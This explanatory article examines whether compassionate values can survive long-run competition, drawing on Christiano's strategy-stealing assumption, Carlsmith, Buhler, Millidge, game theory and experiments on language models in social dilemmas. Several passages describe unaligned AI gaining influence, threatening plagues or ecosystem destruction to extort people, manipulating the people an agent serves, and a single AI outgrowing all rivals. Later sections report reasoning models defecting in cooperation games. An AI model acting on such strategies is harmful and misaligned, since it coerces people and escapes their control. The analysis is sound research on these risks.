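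These figures depend on the assumed advantage, which nobody has measured. Under the same equation, the group would take about 46 years to reach half of the population if its advantage were 10 per cent a year, and about 460 years if it were 10 per cent a decade. The model shows that a steady advantage is enough for the group to become a majority, but the argument also needs patience to produce that advantage. Crawford himself disputes all three premises, partly because some of the people who care most about the future are fanatics.

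A commenter on Christiano's essay identified three assumptions he had left unstated. Before much more evolution took place, people would have to build systems that reason from distant goals and keep their values. They would have to give those systems the altruistic values that people still had. And the systems would have to beat, or at least survive alongside, competitors with shorter horizons and less stable values.

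Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with the transition to machine intelligence, during which people's values could change in important ways. He put the chance that people would handle it well above 50 per cent but below 90. The third assumption worried him less, because a competitor that cannot reason about the future seems weak in the long run. He thought such a competitor could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

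The commenter then explained that the systems people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if they reasoned well about the future. This is a stronger objection than the one Christiano answered. Shulman's Eudaimonians lose almost no efficiency by having a distant purpose, because it is a short text in a large machine that needs a guidance system anyway. If stable values instead required slower or more cautious thinking, agents with those values would lose efficiency every year, and the losses would compound as the helper's gifts do.

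### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later named the idea that agents with good values can match their rivals by copying what works after the strategy-stealing argument, a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, an extra mark on the board can never hurt the player who owns it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. If it ever called for a square she had already taken, she could play anywhere else. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

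"Stealing" in this proof means that the first player uses a strategy the second player could have used. The proof relies on both sides having the same moves available, with the same results, and it does not show what a good strategy would look like.

Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* applied the idea of symmetry to large groups. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares always add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares. Taylor proved that if a coalition has at least *m* times as many players as its opponents, where *m* is a whole number, and knows their strategy, then it can expect to receive at least this fraction of the prize:

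m / (m + 1)

To prove this, she divided the larger coalition into *m* groups, each the same size as the opposing side, and had every group independently use the opponents' strategy. The opponents and the *m* groups are then in identical positions, so all *m* + 1 must expect the same share, which is at most 1/(*m* + 1) of the prize. With 99 groups against one, the larger coalition can expect at least 99 per cent. The groups do not need to coordinate with one another, which matters because a small coalition may find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round.

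The theorem guarantees less when the sides are closer in size. A coalition of 60 per cent of the players can copy the other 40 per cent only once, so it is guaranteed only half of the prize. In the comments, Taylor agreed with a reader that her result guaranteed at most a share proportional to size. The reader then found that a majority can sometimes get less than that.

A patient altruist facing a single rival of equal size can expect half of the prize in a symmetric game, but a small group of patient altruists facing a united majority cannot count on keeping even its small share. Taylor described a game in which everyone names a number and the players who chose the most popular number divide the prize. A majority can agree on a number picked at random from a very long list. Anyone outside the majority has almost no chance of guessing that number, so the majority takes nearly everything.

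In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano used Taylor's argument to consider a world where people control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI, whose goals are not those of the people it affects, controls 1 per cent. People might hope that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then end up serving purposes they like. This follows only if, for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, an equally large group of people could use a similar strategy to capture as much "flexible influence". Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption.

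He used "flexible influence" to mean influence whose holders can decide later what to do with it. He needed this qualification because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. A rival that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can start planning for that at once, while people must gather resources that will still be useful once they decide. Money is one such resource, since an AI working for people can follow the same investment strategy as its rival and pay the proceeds into a different account. Shulman's probes would also provide flexible influence if they carried no detailed plan and waited for orders.

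Some strategies are harder to copy. People can gain influence by working mainly with those who share their values, and a rival can copy this only if its own values are at least as common. A parliament with obscure procedural rules may favour one set of values in a way that opponents cannot copy, unless they can still set up a different parliament. Christiano admitted there was no clean argument for his assumption. He considered it plausible enough to serve as a default while people looked for ways it could fail, and he listed eleven possible failures himself.

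Taylor had already noticed that copying is harder in real life than in her games, where two players can take exactly the same action. The best way to gain real resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. To profit from a rival's plan, a mining company would have to copy the way the rival chooses a plan to suit its circumstances, rather than dig in the same hole. Taylor did not think it was obvious how to do that.

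Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson about the cosmic commons in 1998, asked in the comments on Christiano's post how the AI that Christiano wanted to build could use the same planning procedure as an unaligned AI. The unaligned AI plans for a definite long-term goal, while Christiano's would serve its users' short-term preferences and have no long-term goal of its own.

Christiano replied that it would not need to watch the rival and copy its moves. It could look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals, and the assumption was that good plans for a particular distant goal can be translated into such a strategy. He also had broader short-term preferences in mind than Wei Dai supposed. He was thinking more of a request to gain flexible influence and leave the user in control of it than of a request to start a car company.

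Wei Dai then asked what would happen if the user did not realise that a kind of resource was valuable. Christiano answered that a user who expected the resources other agents were gathering to be more useful would want the AI to gather them too, so the AI would do better in the user's own view by copying those agents. To show why this might not be enough, Wei Dai imagined playing chess against a superhuman AI. He would know that his opponent was taking better positions, but knowing this would not help him. His only remedy would be to let his own AI, aimed directly at winning, make every decision.

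In chess, handing every decision to a better strategist has few drawbacks, because the rules define winning. A patient altruist who does the same must first tell the strategist what to aim for. If she cannot yet say what she ultimately wants, she can only ask for power that she can use later, and she may not understand the strategist's plans well enough to check that she is getting it.

Wei Dai also objected to how Christiano treated people who care little about the distant future. Christiano had suggested considering only people's preferences about the long term. He thought that if unaligned AI cared more about the long term than people did, it might gain a one-time advantage, but the basic dynamics would stay the same. Wei Dai found this "too glib", because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared about the long term much more, and by then even a one-time advantage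 could have lost them much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he also worried about people who did not understand or care about the long-term future, especially those who might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

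## The case that some compassionate values stay at a disadvantage

A patient altruist can keep up with its rivals by doing what they do and postponing its kindness, but only if it is willing to act that way and all of its kindness can wait. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith looked for values that fail one of these conditions.

Carlsmith began by separating an agent's values from the labour that serves them. A parent who hires a security guard to protect their children does not need to be strong, because the guard supplies the strength. Similarly, people who could no longer compete as workers might still see their values compete if more capable AI systems worked faithfully for them. Carlsmith granted this for the sake of argument, but thought that some values could still lose influence even if every side had equally capable servants.

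### Waste and disadvantage

Carlsmith distinguishes contests that leave everyone worse off than necessary from contests that good values would lose even without such waste. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate the two well enough.

Suppose two countries each have a budget of 100 and spend 40 of it on weapons. If both spent 10 instead, the military balance would be the same and each would have 30 more for hospitals, so both governments would prefer that. Now suppose one government values weapons for their own sake. It will spend 40 whatever the other does, and it has no reason to agree to mutual cuts. The other government must then either spend 40 as well, giving up the extra 30 for hospitals, or fall behind militarily.

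In the original arms race, both countries lose the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. Such waste can ruin both a patient altruist and a dynasty-builder without shifting influence from one to the other. But when one side enjoys the race, the losses fall on the side that wanted something else.

### Rivals that burn what others would keep

Carlsmith's main example is a pure expander, which he imagined reaching a new galaxy and burning it as fast as possible to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Someone who hoped to fill the galaxy with happy people would not want to do that, and neither would a machine that hoped to fill it with paperclips. Any agent with a use for resources has the same reason to hold back, so the disadvantage is not specific to compassion.

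Shulman's Eudaimonians would also burn some galaxies to reach others sooner, but not every galaxy, since they would then have nothing left to fill with happy people. Shulman's estimate of one part in a trillion covers only the disadvantage of carrying extra instructions, not the disadvantage of leaving some galaxies unburnt. If burning those galaxies added 1 per cent to an expander's speed, then after a billion light-years of travel it would be 10 million light-years ahead, about four times the distance from our galaxy to Andromeda. Carlsmith said that he was no expert on the physics and that nobody knows whether burning resources would bring such an advantage.

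A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that no full locusts exist today, and that any that develop will start out as partial ones. Carlsmith replied that the pressure would still favor becoming more like a full locust. An agent that first wants territory as a means, and later comes to want it for its own sake, may gain a slight advantage at each step.

He also wondered whether a world of pure expanders would be as empty as people tend to assume. Its inhabitants would probably need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, that world would contain a lot of consciousness. Cooperation might benefit them too, although he doubted that they would extend it to the weak. He still found it plausible that such a world would be very bad.

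### Moves that compassion rules out

Side constraints put an agent at a disadvantage whenever the forbidden act would have worked. Suppose two equally good firms bid for ten contracts, and the officials in charge of three of them take bribes. A firm that refuses to bribe can expect to win half of the other seven, or 3.5, while a rival that bribes can expect to win 6.5. Patience does not help the honest firm, because winning the other three contracts would require paying bribes now. A patient altruist without side constraints might pay them, so this disadvantage applies only to some compassionate agents. It also disappears if the rival refuses to bribe.

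An agent with no absolute rules may still object to what a winning strategy does to others. Carlsmith worried that the most competitive strategies might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. He cautioned that the success of liberal societies over dictatorships, from which people often take comfort, is evidence from about a hundred years and only a few possible political systems.

Buhler turned a similar worry into a prediction about which values would spread through space. He compared agents with "humane values," who want pleasure and object to suffering, with "positive utilitarians," who want pleasure and do not mind suffering. Both groups want territory because they can create more pleasure with it. But expansion may cause suffering, and only the humane agents see that as a reason not to expand.

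Suppose that expansion at full speed would produce 10 units of pleasure and 4 of suffering, where one unit of suffering cancels out one of pleasure. The positive utilitarians value this result at 10, and the humane agents at 6. Precautions would reduce the suffering to 0.4 units, but they would also reduce the territory by a fifth, and with it the pleasure to 8 units. The humane agents value this result at 7.6, so they take the precautions and end up with a fifth less territory than the positive utilitarians. Buhler called this effect the "Upside-focused Colonist Curse".

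Buhler accepted that agents who only want to create happiness, like the Eudaimonians, might lose little by waiting. Preventing suffering is harder to postpone. Colonists may run simulations that help them plan but contain minds that suffer, and that suffering will happen before the race ends. They may also meet other civilisations, and they need to work out beforehand how to avoid a terrible war.

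Humane agents also have more to fear from mistakes. If a malevolent group takes over a project to create happy minds, or a small error changes the project's aims, it might create vast numbers of miserable minds instead. A humane agent would consider that far worse than an empty universe, while a positive utilitarian would regret only the lost happiness, so the humane agent would put more resources into safeguards from the beginning.

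A commenter on Buhler's essay questioned whether effort spent on such concerns slows anyone down. Religious people put much effort into worship, yet the commenter had the impression, without citing a source, that they are healthier and have more children than other people. Buhler replied that values face little selection during the present "dream time", and that religions would probably have spread less if their followers had cared more about the suffering of those they wanted to convert. He thought the curse followed almost trivially from his general thesis about grabby values, but was deeply uncertain how much it matters.

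### Dependants, threats and present needs

Christiano listed eleven ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and several of them also come from what an agent values. One is the need to keep fragile people alive. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need, and an agent that protects people could not make an equally effective threat. Christiano noted that the AI might be vulnerable too, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. The agent protecting people could in principle put them into cold storage and revive them later, but he expected most people to hate that idea.

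If an agent's goal is to do whatever the people it serves want, a rival can also redirect it by manipulating those people. They could avoid this by talking to outsiders only under strict controls, but they may refuse to accept such limits.

In another example, 99 per cent of agents have one set of values and 1 per cent have different values. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't copy this strategy if it cares too much about the world for its threat to be believable. Christiano had no strong view on how serious such bargaining problems were, though he could imagine that they were a big deal. He worried less about agents that are merely reckless, because he thought it much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident.

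Most compassionate people also care about those alive now. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of them on gaining influence over the distant future, while people hold 99 per cent and spend a tenth of theirs on it. If influence follows spending, the AI gets about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano thought the majority might recover some of the loss, for example by taxing savers. He expected people's short-term wishes to be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he was not confident.

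### Keeping, spreading and examining values

An agent that cares whether its successors share its aims has to work to make sure that they do, which puts it at a disadvantage to an agent that doesn't care. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to make this disadvantage very small for space probes. It is larger for a charity, which may have to turn down its most capable applicants because it doubts that they believe in its mission.

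Christiano imagined a sixteenth-century noble who had very specific wishes for the distant future but no clear way to bring them about. A noble who trusted later generations to become wiser only had to wait and keep civilisation from doing anything rash. Values that tolerate change are therefore easier to fulfil, and Christiano was fairly relaxed about ordinary drift in values between human generations because his own values tolerate much of it.

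Some values may also be easier to spread by argument. Christiano suggested that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win converts faster than a subtle set of values. A group with subtle values cannot copy this success without preaching something simpler than it believes. Simple values may help in negotiations too, because the parties can write down an explicit compromise instead of designing a government for their shared resources.

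Agents that do not examine their values can act sooner. Carlsmith described an agent whose strategy causes a lot of suffering. The agent would be appalled if it thought about this, but it never does. A commenter on the talk added that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first.

In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a participant argued that a country far behind the leading economy could overtake it by building the first Dyson swarm, a huge array of solar collectors around the sun. If this is right, a rich and thoughtful power could lose to a poorer one that didn't stop to think. Christiano pointed out that our decisions change the date of space settlement by decades, whereas astronomical events take billions of years. A delay would therefore waste few of the universe's resources, but a rival could still claim them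 in the meantime.

### How much a penalty costs

Whether any of these disadvantages is serious depends on its size and on how long growth continues. If a rival doubles its resources *n* times, and a compassionate agent's growth rate is lower by a fraction *p*, the agent doubles only *n*(1 − *p*) times. If they start out equal, the rival ends up larger by a factor of

2ⁿᵖ

Forty doublings would take a civilisation from one star to about a trillion. Over that stretch, the penalty has the following effects.

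| Reduction in growth rate | Agent's doublings | Rival's size relative to the agent | Agent's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.6 | 1.32 times | 43% |
| 5% | 38 | 4 times | 20% |
| 10% | 36 | 16 times | 6% |
| 25% | 30 | 1,024 times | 0.1% |

With a 1 per cent penalty, the agent would fall behind by sixteen to one only after 400 doublings. No civilisation could grow that much, because 400 doublings multiply the starting amount by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a penalty this small is tolerable unless wars or other disasters repeatedly destroy what the agents have built and force them to grow again.

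A large head start helps compassionate agents, but it doesn't always keep them ahead. If they begin with 99 per cent of all resources and grow 10 per cent more slowly than their rivals, they still hold 86 per cent after the rivals have doubled their resources forty times. If they grow 25 per cent more slowly, they hold only about 9 per cent by then.

These figures apply only to sacrifices that reduce growth year after year. An agent that gives up a quarter of its resources once, and then grows as fast as its rival, leaves the rival one third larger forever. Protecting the people on Earth might be a similarly limited burden, since it need not take more resources as their protector expands from one star to a trillion. A side constraint that permanently rules out the most profitable investments is more dangerous. Even a single delay can leave an agent far behind. If it waits to reflect while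 its rival doubles ten times, the rival will be 1,024 times as large, as in the last row of the table.

### Physical limits and the case for defence

The speed of light limits how much a pure expander can gain by burning more fuel. If a probe already travels at 99 per cent of the speed of light, doubling its kinetic energy raises its speed only to about 99.7 per cent, and no amount of energy can raise it above 100.

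How much the remaining difference in speed matters depends on where the rivals start. If two civilisations start a billion light-years apart and expand towards each other, one that is 1 per cent slower still gets 49.7 per cent of the line between them. If they start from the same place, the faster one reaches every distant galaxy first. An altruist should therefore worry less about pure expanders in remote parts of the universe than about a group that breaks away from its own civilisation. Carlsmith guessed that life is so rare that we may never meet aliens.

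Another reply is that a galaxy may be easier to defend than to seize. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) considered wars between civilisations that have already colonised different galaxies, though he warned that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he argued that an invasion fleet could not hide. To stop at its target, the fleet would have to either point its exhaust towards the defenders, probably for thousands of years, or drag a magnetic sail, whose friction gives off radiation in every direction. An attacker that wanted only to destroy the target would not need to slow down, but a pure expander would, because it wants the galaxy's resources.

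Other writers think attackers have the advantage in space, because defenders there lack the concealment and fortified positions that help them on land. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people told him that defence would win. If defence does not win, altruists will have to match the expanders' weapons as well as their speed, and the expanders may enjoy building weapons.

One commenter on his talk saw perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects. The commenter argued that targets in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach in good time, so an owner could protect them with a small fraction of its resources unless the attacker used far more. From this the commenter estimated that leaving pure expanders entirely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter's major counterargument was that the most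 efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge incoming fire, so a civilisation that wanted safety would have to build less efficient ones.

The 20 per cent estimate seems to assume that altruists lose everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is. But defence protects only what an agent already holds. Rob Wiblin presented Millidge's analysis in the *80,000 Hours* podcast episode *We can guess what intergalactic war would look like*. According to a summary of the episode, an early phase of settlement may largely decide who holds the universe's resources in the long run. If expanders took half of the territory in that phase and made nothing valuable with it, easy defence would make the loss permanent. With the commenter's 80 per cent chance that defence is easier, the expected loss compared with a universe without expanders would then be 60 per cent.

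### Advantages on the other side

Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the rival from all possible value systems. It would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over good values. But the dangerous ones may never arise, and the rivals that do may have scruples or dependants too. He also doubted that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and an agent that wins one kind of contest may likewise do badly in another.

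Some asymmetries may directly favour compassionate agents. A commenter on Buhler's essay cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it values tolerance, truth and openness to criticism. A society that suppressed them would accumulate errors and eventually fail to solve the problems that expansion raises. The commenter also expected a society that corrects its errors to make moral progress, but such a society could perhaps become very good at physics without caring much about suffering.

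Christiano concluded that his assumption was not really true but a good enough approximation to work with. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false in important ways. They differ partly because Christiano was mostly comparing people with an AI that wants to use resources for something, while Carlsmith included rivals that only want to consume them.

The commenter who gave the 80 per cent estimate set aside the possibility that empty space could be made to collapse, which could matter more than any advantage in growth. Physicists have speculated that empty space could fall into a lower-energy state, and that the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Based on reports from the best-informed people they had heard from, the commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that an advanced civilisation could trigger something like this. If so, even an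 agent with few resources might be able to destroy everyone else.

A pure expander would have little reason to do so, because it would lose its own territory. A reader of Buhler's essay suggested that agents who care above all about preventing suffering might do it deliberately, defeating the positive utilitarians but dying themselves. Buhler, who had not thought much about this, replied that selection for such agents seemed much less straightforward than the gradual selection he had described, which favours agents that care less about suffering.

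## The case that competition rewards cooperation

Helping others often brings returns, which the arguments so far have mostly left out. A farmer who lends his neighbour a plough is more likely to be lent a cart when he needs one, and neighbours soon stop lending to a farmer who steals ploughs. If such returns are large enough, helpful agents outcompete ruthless ones.

Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a keynote from December 2025, applied this idea to a future in which very many AI systems compete. He responded to *Meditations on Moloch* by pointing out that fierce competition also produced human beings, who love their friends, so such competition can leave more than the drive to reproduce.

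### Coalitions and counter-strategies

Groups usually beat individuals. If one agent holds 30 units of power and seven others hold 10 each, the first is stronger than any of the others but weaker than all seven together, who hold 70. Millidge said there is a big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody", and he expects coalitions to matter most in that gap.

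An alliance of the seven lasts only if its members trust one another, because each would prefer to let the other six do the fighting. Millidge thinks that many human feelings evolved to solve this problem. Friendship gives people allies when they are in trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who grows too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and charity that parents can teach their children.

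A successful strategy also gives everyone else a reason to counter it. Suppose a ruthless kind of agent grows at 8 per cent a year while it is rare, and other kinds grow at 5 per cent. As it spreads, the others invest in locks, guards and alliances, which reduce its growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point for each percentage point of its share of the population. When that share reaches 30 per cent, the ruthless kind also grows at 5 per cent, so its share stops rising. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge offered it as one reason why many kinds of plankton coexist in the ocean despite competing fiercely in much the same water.

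Neither mechanism is enough to protect compassion. Diversity can exist without compassion, as it does among plankton, and the best response to one ruthless strategy may be another ruthless one. A coalition needs its members to be loyal to one another, but criminal gangs can have that loyalty too. Millidge therefore claimed only that cooperative values evolve under certain conditions, and he listed six.

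- Agents have roughly equal power, so nobody can ignore a coalition of the rest.
- They can gain from dealing with one another. Two agents with exactly opposed goals have nothing to trade.
- They can cheat and deceive, but they can also deter one another from doing so.
- They remember past dealings and know one another's reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to act together.
- Their computing power is limited, so they follow general rules such as "thou shalt not steal" instead of working out each time whether theft would pay.

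Millidge thought that AI systems might cooperate much better than people, because they could have longer memories and might be able to read one another's thoughts directly. But the same abilities could also make power less equal. In his example, a pharaoh who wanted a larger empire had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send out copies of itself instead. Without unreliable subordinates to manage, one agent might grow until it had more power than everybody else.

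### Why repetition matters

The condition about memory and reputation rests on a standard result about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *w* of another. One player uses a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. A partner who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points, because the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *w*). A partner who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) on average. Cooperating is at least as good if

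w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

A defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round. When *w* is 0.5, the players can expect one later round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |

Cooperating with a more forgiving partner is worthwhile only if the game is likely to last longer. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A player facing it can defect in every other round and score 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if *w* is at least two-thirds.

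A long future makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If everyone else always defects, a lone tit-for-tat player does slightly worse than they do, because it scores one point less in the first round of every game. To do better, it needs to meet other tit-for-tat players. When *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players can expect 30 points each from a game, and two constant defectors 10 each. In a mixed game, the defector can expect 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If players meet at random, tit-for-tat therefore spreads once it makes up more than about 6 per cent (one-seventeenth) of the population.

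Cooperation breaks down if two selfish players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both will defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

An impatient agent behaves as if the game were likely to end sooner. If the chance of another round is 0.75 but the agent values points in each round only 60 per cent as much as points in the round before, it acts as though the chance were 0.45, and defects. Short-term power seekers therefore lose partners that more patient agents keep. But a far-sighted agent that cared only about itself would keep those partners too, so repetition favours patient agents whether or not they are compassionate.

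### Extortion and generosity

A selfish player can do better than simply trading favours if its partner adapts to it. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). Their extortioner decides each move at random, with odds that depend on what happened in the last round. One version cooperates with a probability of 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, and 7/26 after it exploits its partner. It never cooperates after both defect. In a long game, these odds fix how the two players' average payoffs relate, whatever the partner does:

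extortioner's payoff − 1 = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

Against an extortioner, a partner that always defects ends up with 1 point a round. A partner that always cooperates gets about 1.91, the most it can get, but falls further behind the extortioner, which gets 3.73.

Extortioners do badly against one another. Each demands three times the other's gain above 1 point, and both demands can be met only if both score exactly 1 point.

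*From extortion to generosity* (2013), by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, found that generous strategies of this kind do better in evolving populations. A generous player rewards cooperation, forgives some defections, and takes the larger loss when the two players fall short of full cooperation. Suppose its score always falls below the 3 points for full cooperation by twice as much as its partner's does. Solving the two players' equations gives these long-run averages.

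| | When the partner is an extortioner | When the partner is generous |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner gets | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Generous player gets | 1.4 | 3.0 |

An extortioner outscores a generous player when they meet, averaging 2.2 to the generous player's 1.4. But a generous player gets more than an extortioner would from either kind of partner, so generosity spreads in a large population of the two, whatever the starting mix. Among constant defectors, generous players still need other generous players to do well. With one set of odds that produces these averages, a generous player gets only about 0.78 from a constant defector, while constant defectors get 1 from one another.

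Population size matters because a player never plays against itself. A lone generous player among four extortioners scores 1.4 while they average 1.3, but among two it still scores 1.4 while they average 1.6. Stewart and Plotkin likewise found that generosity succeeds in all but the smallest populations. This is encouraging for a market with thousands of firms, but much less so for a world with two or three great powers, where beating one rival may be enough to win.

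### When concern for others pays

An entirely selfish player can use a generous strategy, so selection favours compassionate agents only if it rewards concern for others as a motive.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that motives such as guilt and sympathy can help people compete when others can see those motives. Suppose a shopkeeper needs a manager for a distant branch, where she could never detect theft. She wants someone who would feel too guilty to steal. If guilt and sympathy show in people's faces and are hard to fake, honest applicants will get such jobs. A purely calculating applicant cannot credibly promise to be honest, because he would gain by stealing.

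Suppose caring people cooperate in single-round games and selfish people defect, with the same payoffs as before. If a caring person gives up half a point, they can find out who else is caring and play only with them, which leaves a net 2.5 points. Selfish people then have to play one another for 1 point each, so caring people spread. But once caring people make up more than five-sixths of the population, they can expect more than 2.5 points from a random partner, so they stop checking. Selfish people can then exploit them, and the selfish share rises again. The population settles at about five-sixths caring.

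Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the question more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, agents act on their preferences, but selection depends only on the points they earn. If agents can see one another's preferences, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, which in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual cooperation. If preferences are completely hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could earn more points by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is mutual defection.

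Making preferences visible can help spiteful agents as well as kind ones. In a dispute over territory, for example, an agent may get its way if others can see that it prefers ruin to retreat.

Concern for others can also survive out of sight if like meets like. The encyclopedia's altruists did well when they met only other altruists, and Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull extended the idea to motives in *Homo Moralis* (2013). They considered agents that give some weight, κ, to asking what would happen if their partner acted as they do:

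value of an act = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner did the same

An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 always does what would be best if both agents did it. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours a κ equal to the degree of assortment, which measures how much more likely an agent is to meet its own kind than by chance. With the payoffs above, an agent cooperates with a cooperator if its κ is at least 0.5. It may not care how its partner fares, though. It is acting on a principle that happens to benefit partners who resemble it.

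*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a loose parallel in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers gave models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar their partner was to them. These scores could induce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but inducing it became very difficult with more than two players. The scores were only information in a prompt, so the experiments did not show that selection would produce the same behaviour.

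### Agents that can calculate when to defect

One of Millidge's six conditions is limited computing power. He regards many moral rules as shortcuts. "Thou shalt not steal" saves a person from working out each time whether the neighbours would find out and retaliate. Agents that could easily work this out would not need the rule. They might still cooperate, but only through what he calls an "endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect".

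A commenter on the talk replied that dropping a shortcut takes no special intelligence, since people do it whenever a habit stops being useful. On this view, someone who cooperates out of habit will betray an ally soon after noticing that betrayal pays, only a little later than someone who calculates every time. The commenter thought neither was a real friend, unlike people who value their friends for their own sake.

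An agent that can calculate the consequences of its actions doesn't need moral shortcuts, but it still needs final goals, and those may include other people's welfare. Suppose an agent values its partner's points at a fraction *a* of its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 + 3*a* and defecting at 5, since defecting leaves its partner with nothing. It will therefore cooperate if *a* is more than two-thirds. Such an agent can be as good at game theory as any other and still cooperate in the last round. Whether selection would preserve it depends on whether visible motives, assortment or something else compensates for the points it gives up.

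Language models allow a partial test because some, called reasoning models, work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave each model 100 points to keep or contribute to a project. The project doubled contributions and divided them equally among four players, so a contributor got back only 50 of its 100 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. When the researchers made GPT-4o reason in fifteen steps before choosing, it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials.

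They found a similar pattern in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model without extended reasoning | Cooperated, out of 100 | Reasoning counterpart | Cooperated, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 |

Most of the reasoning models defected even though the prompts did not tell the models to maximise their own points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, so reasoning did not always lead to defection.

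Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the contribution game for ten rounds. In each mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points and sharing in what GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. All-o1 groups averaged 740 points, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. Which kind of agent would spread under selection therefore depends on whether competition is mainly within groups or between them.

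*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment in which seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a similar game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. Copies of the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The other reasoning models' averages were between these, though the researchers could afford only one run each for two of them.

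Both experiments left out things that make cooperation advantageous. Li and Shirado did not tell the models in advance that they would play again. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers in every round, so none could build a reputation. An agent calculating its own interest should defect under such conditions. A better test of Millidge's claim is whether such an agent starts to cooperate when it expects to play more rounds.

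Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and varied how long matches were likely to last. Each tournament began with two copies of each of twelve players. Ten were fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the other two were language models told to maximise their scores. After each of the first four phases, higher-scoring players gained copies and lower-scoring players lost them. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

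| Chance of another round | Gemini's cooperation rate | Gemini's final copies, out of 24 | OpenAI model's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's final copies, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

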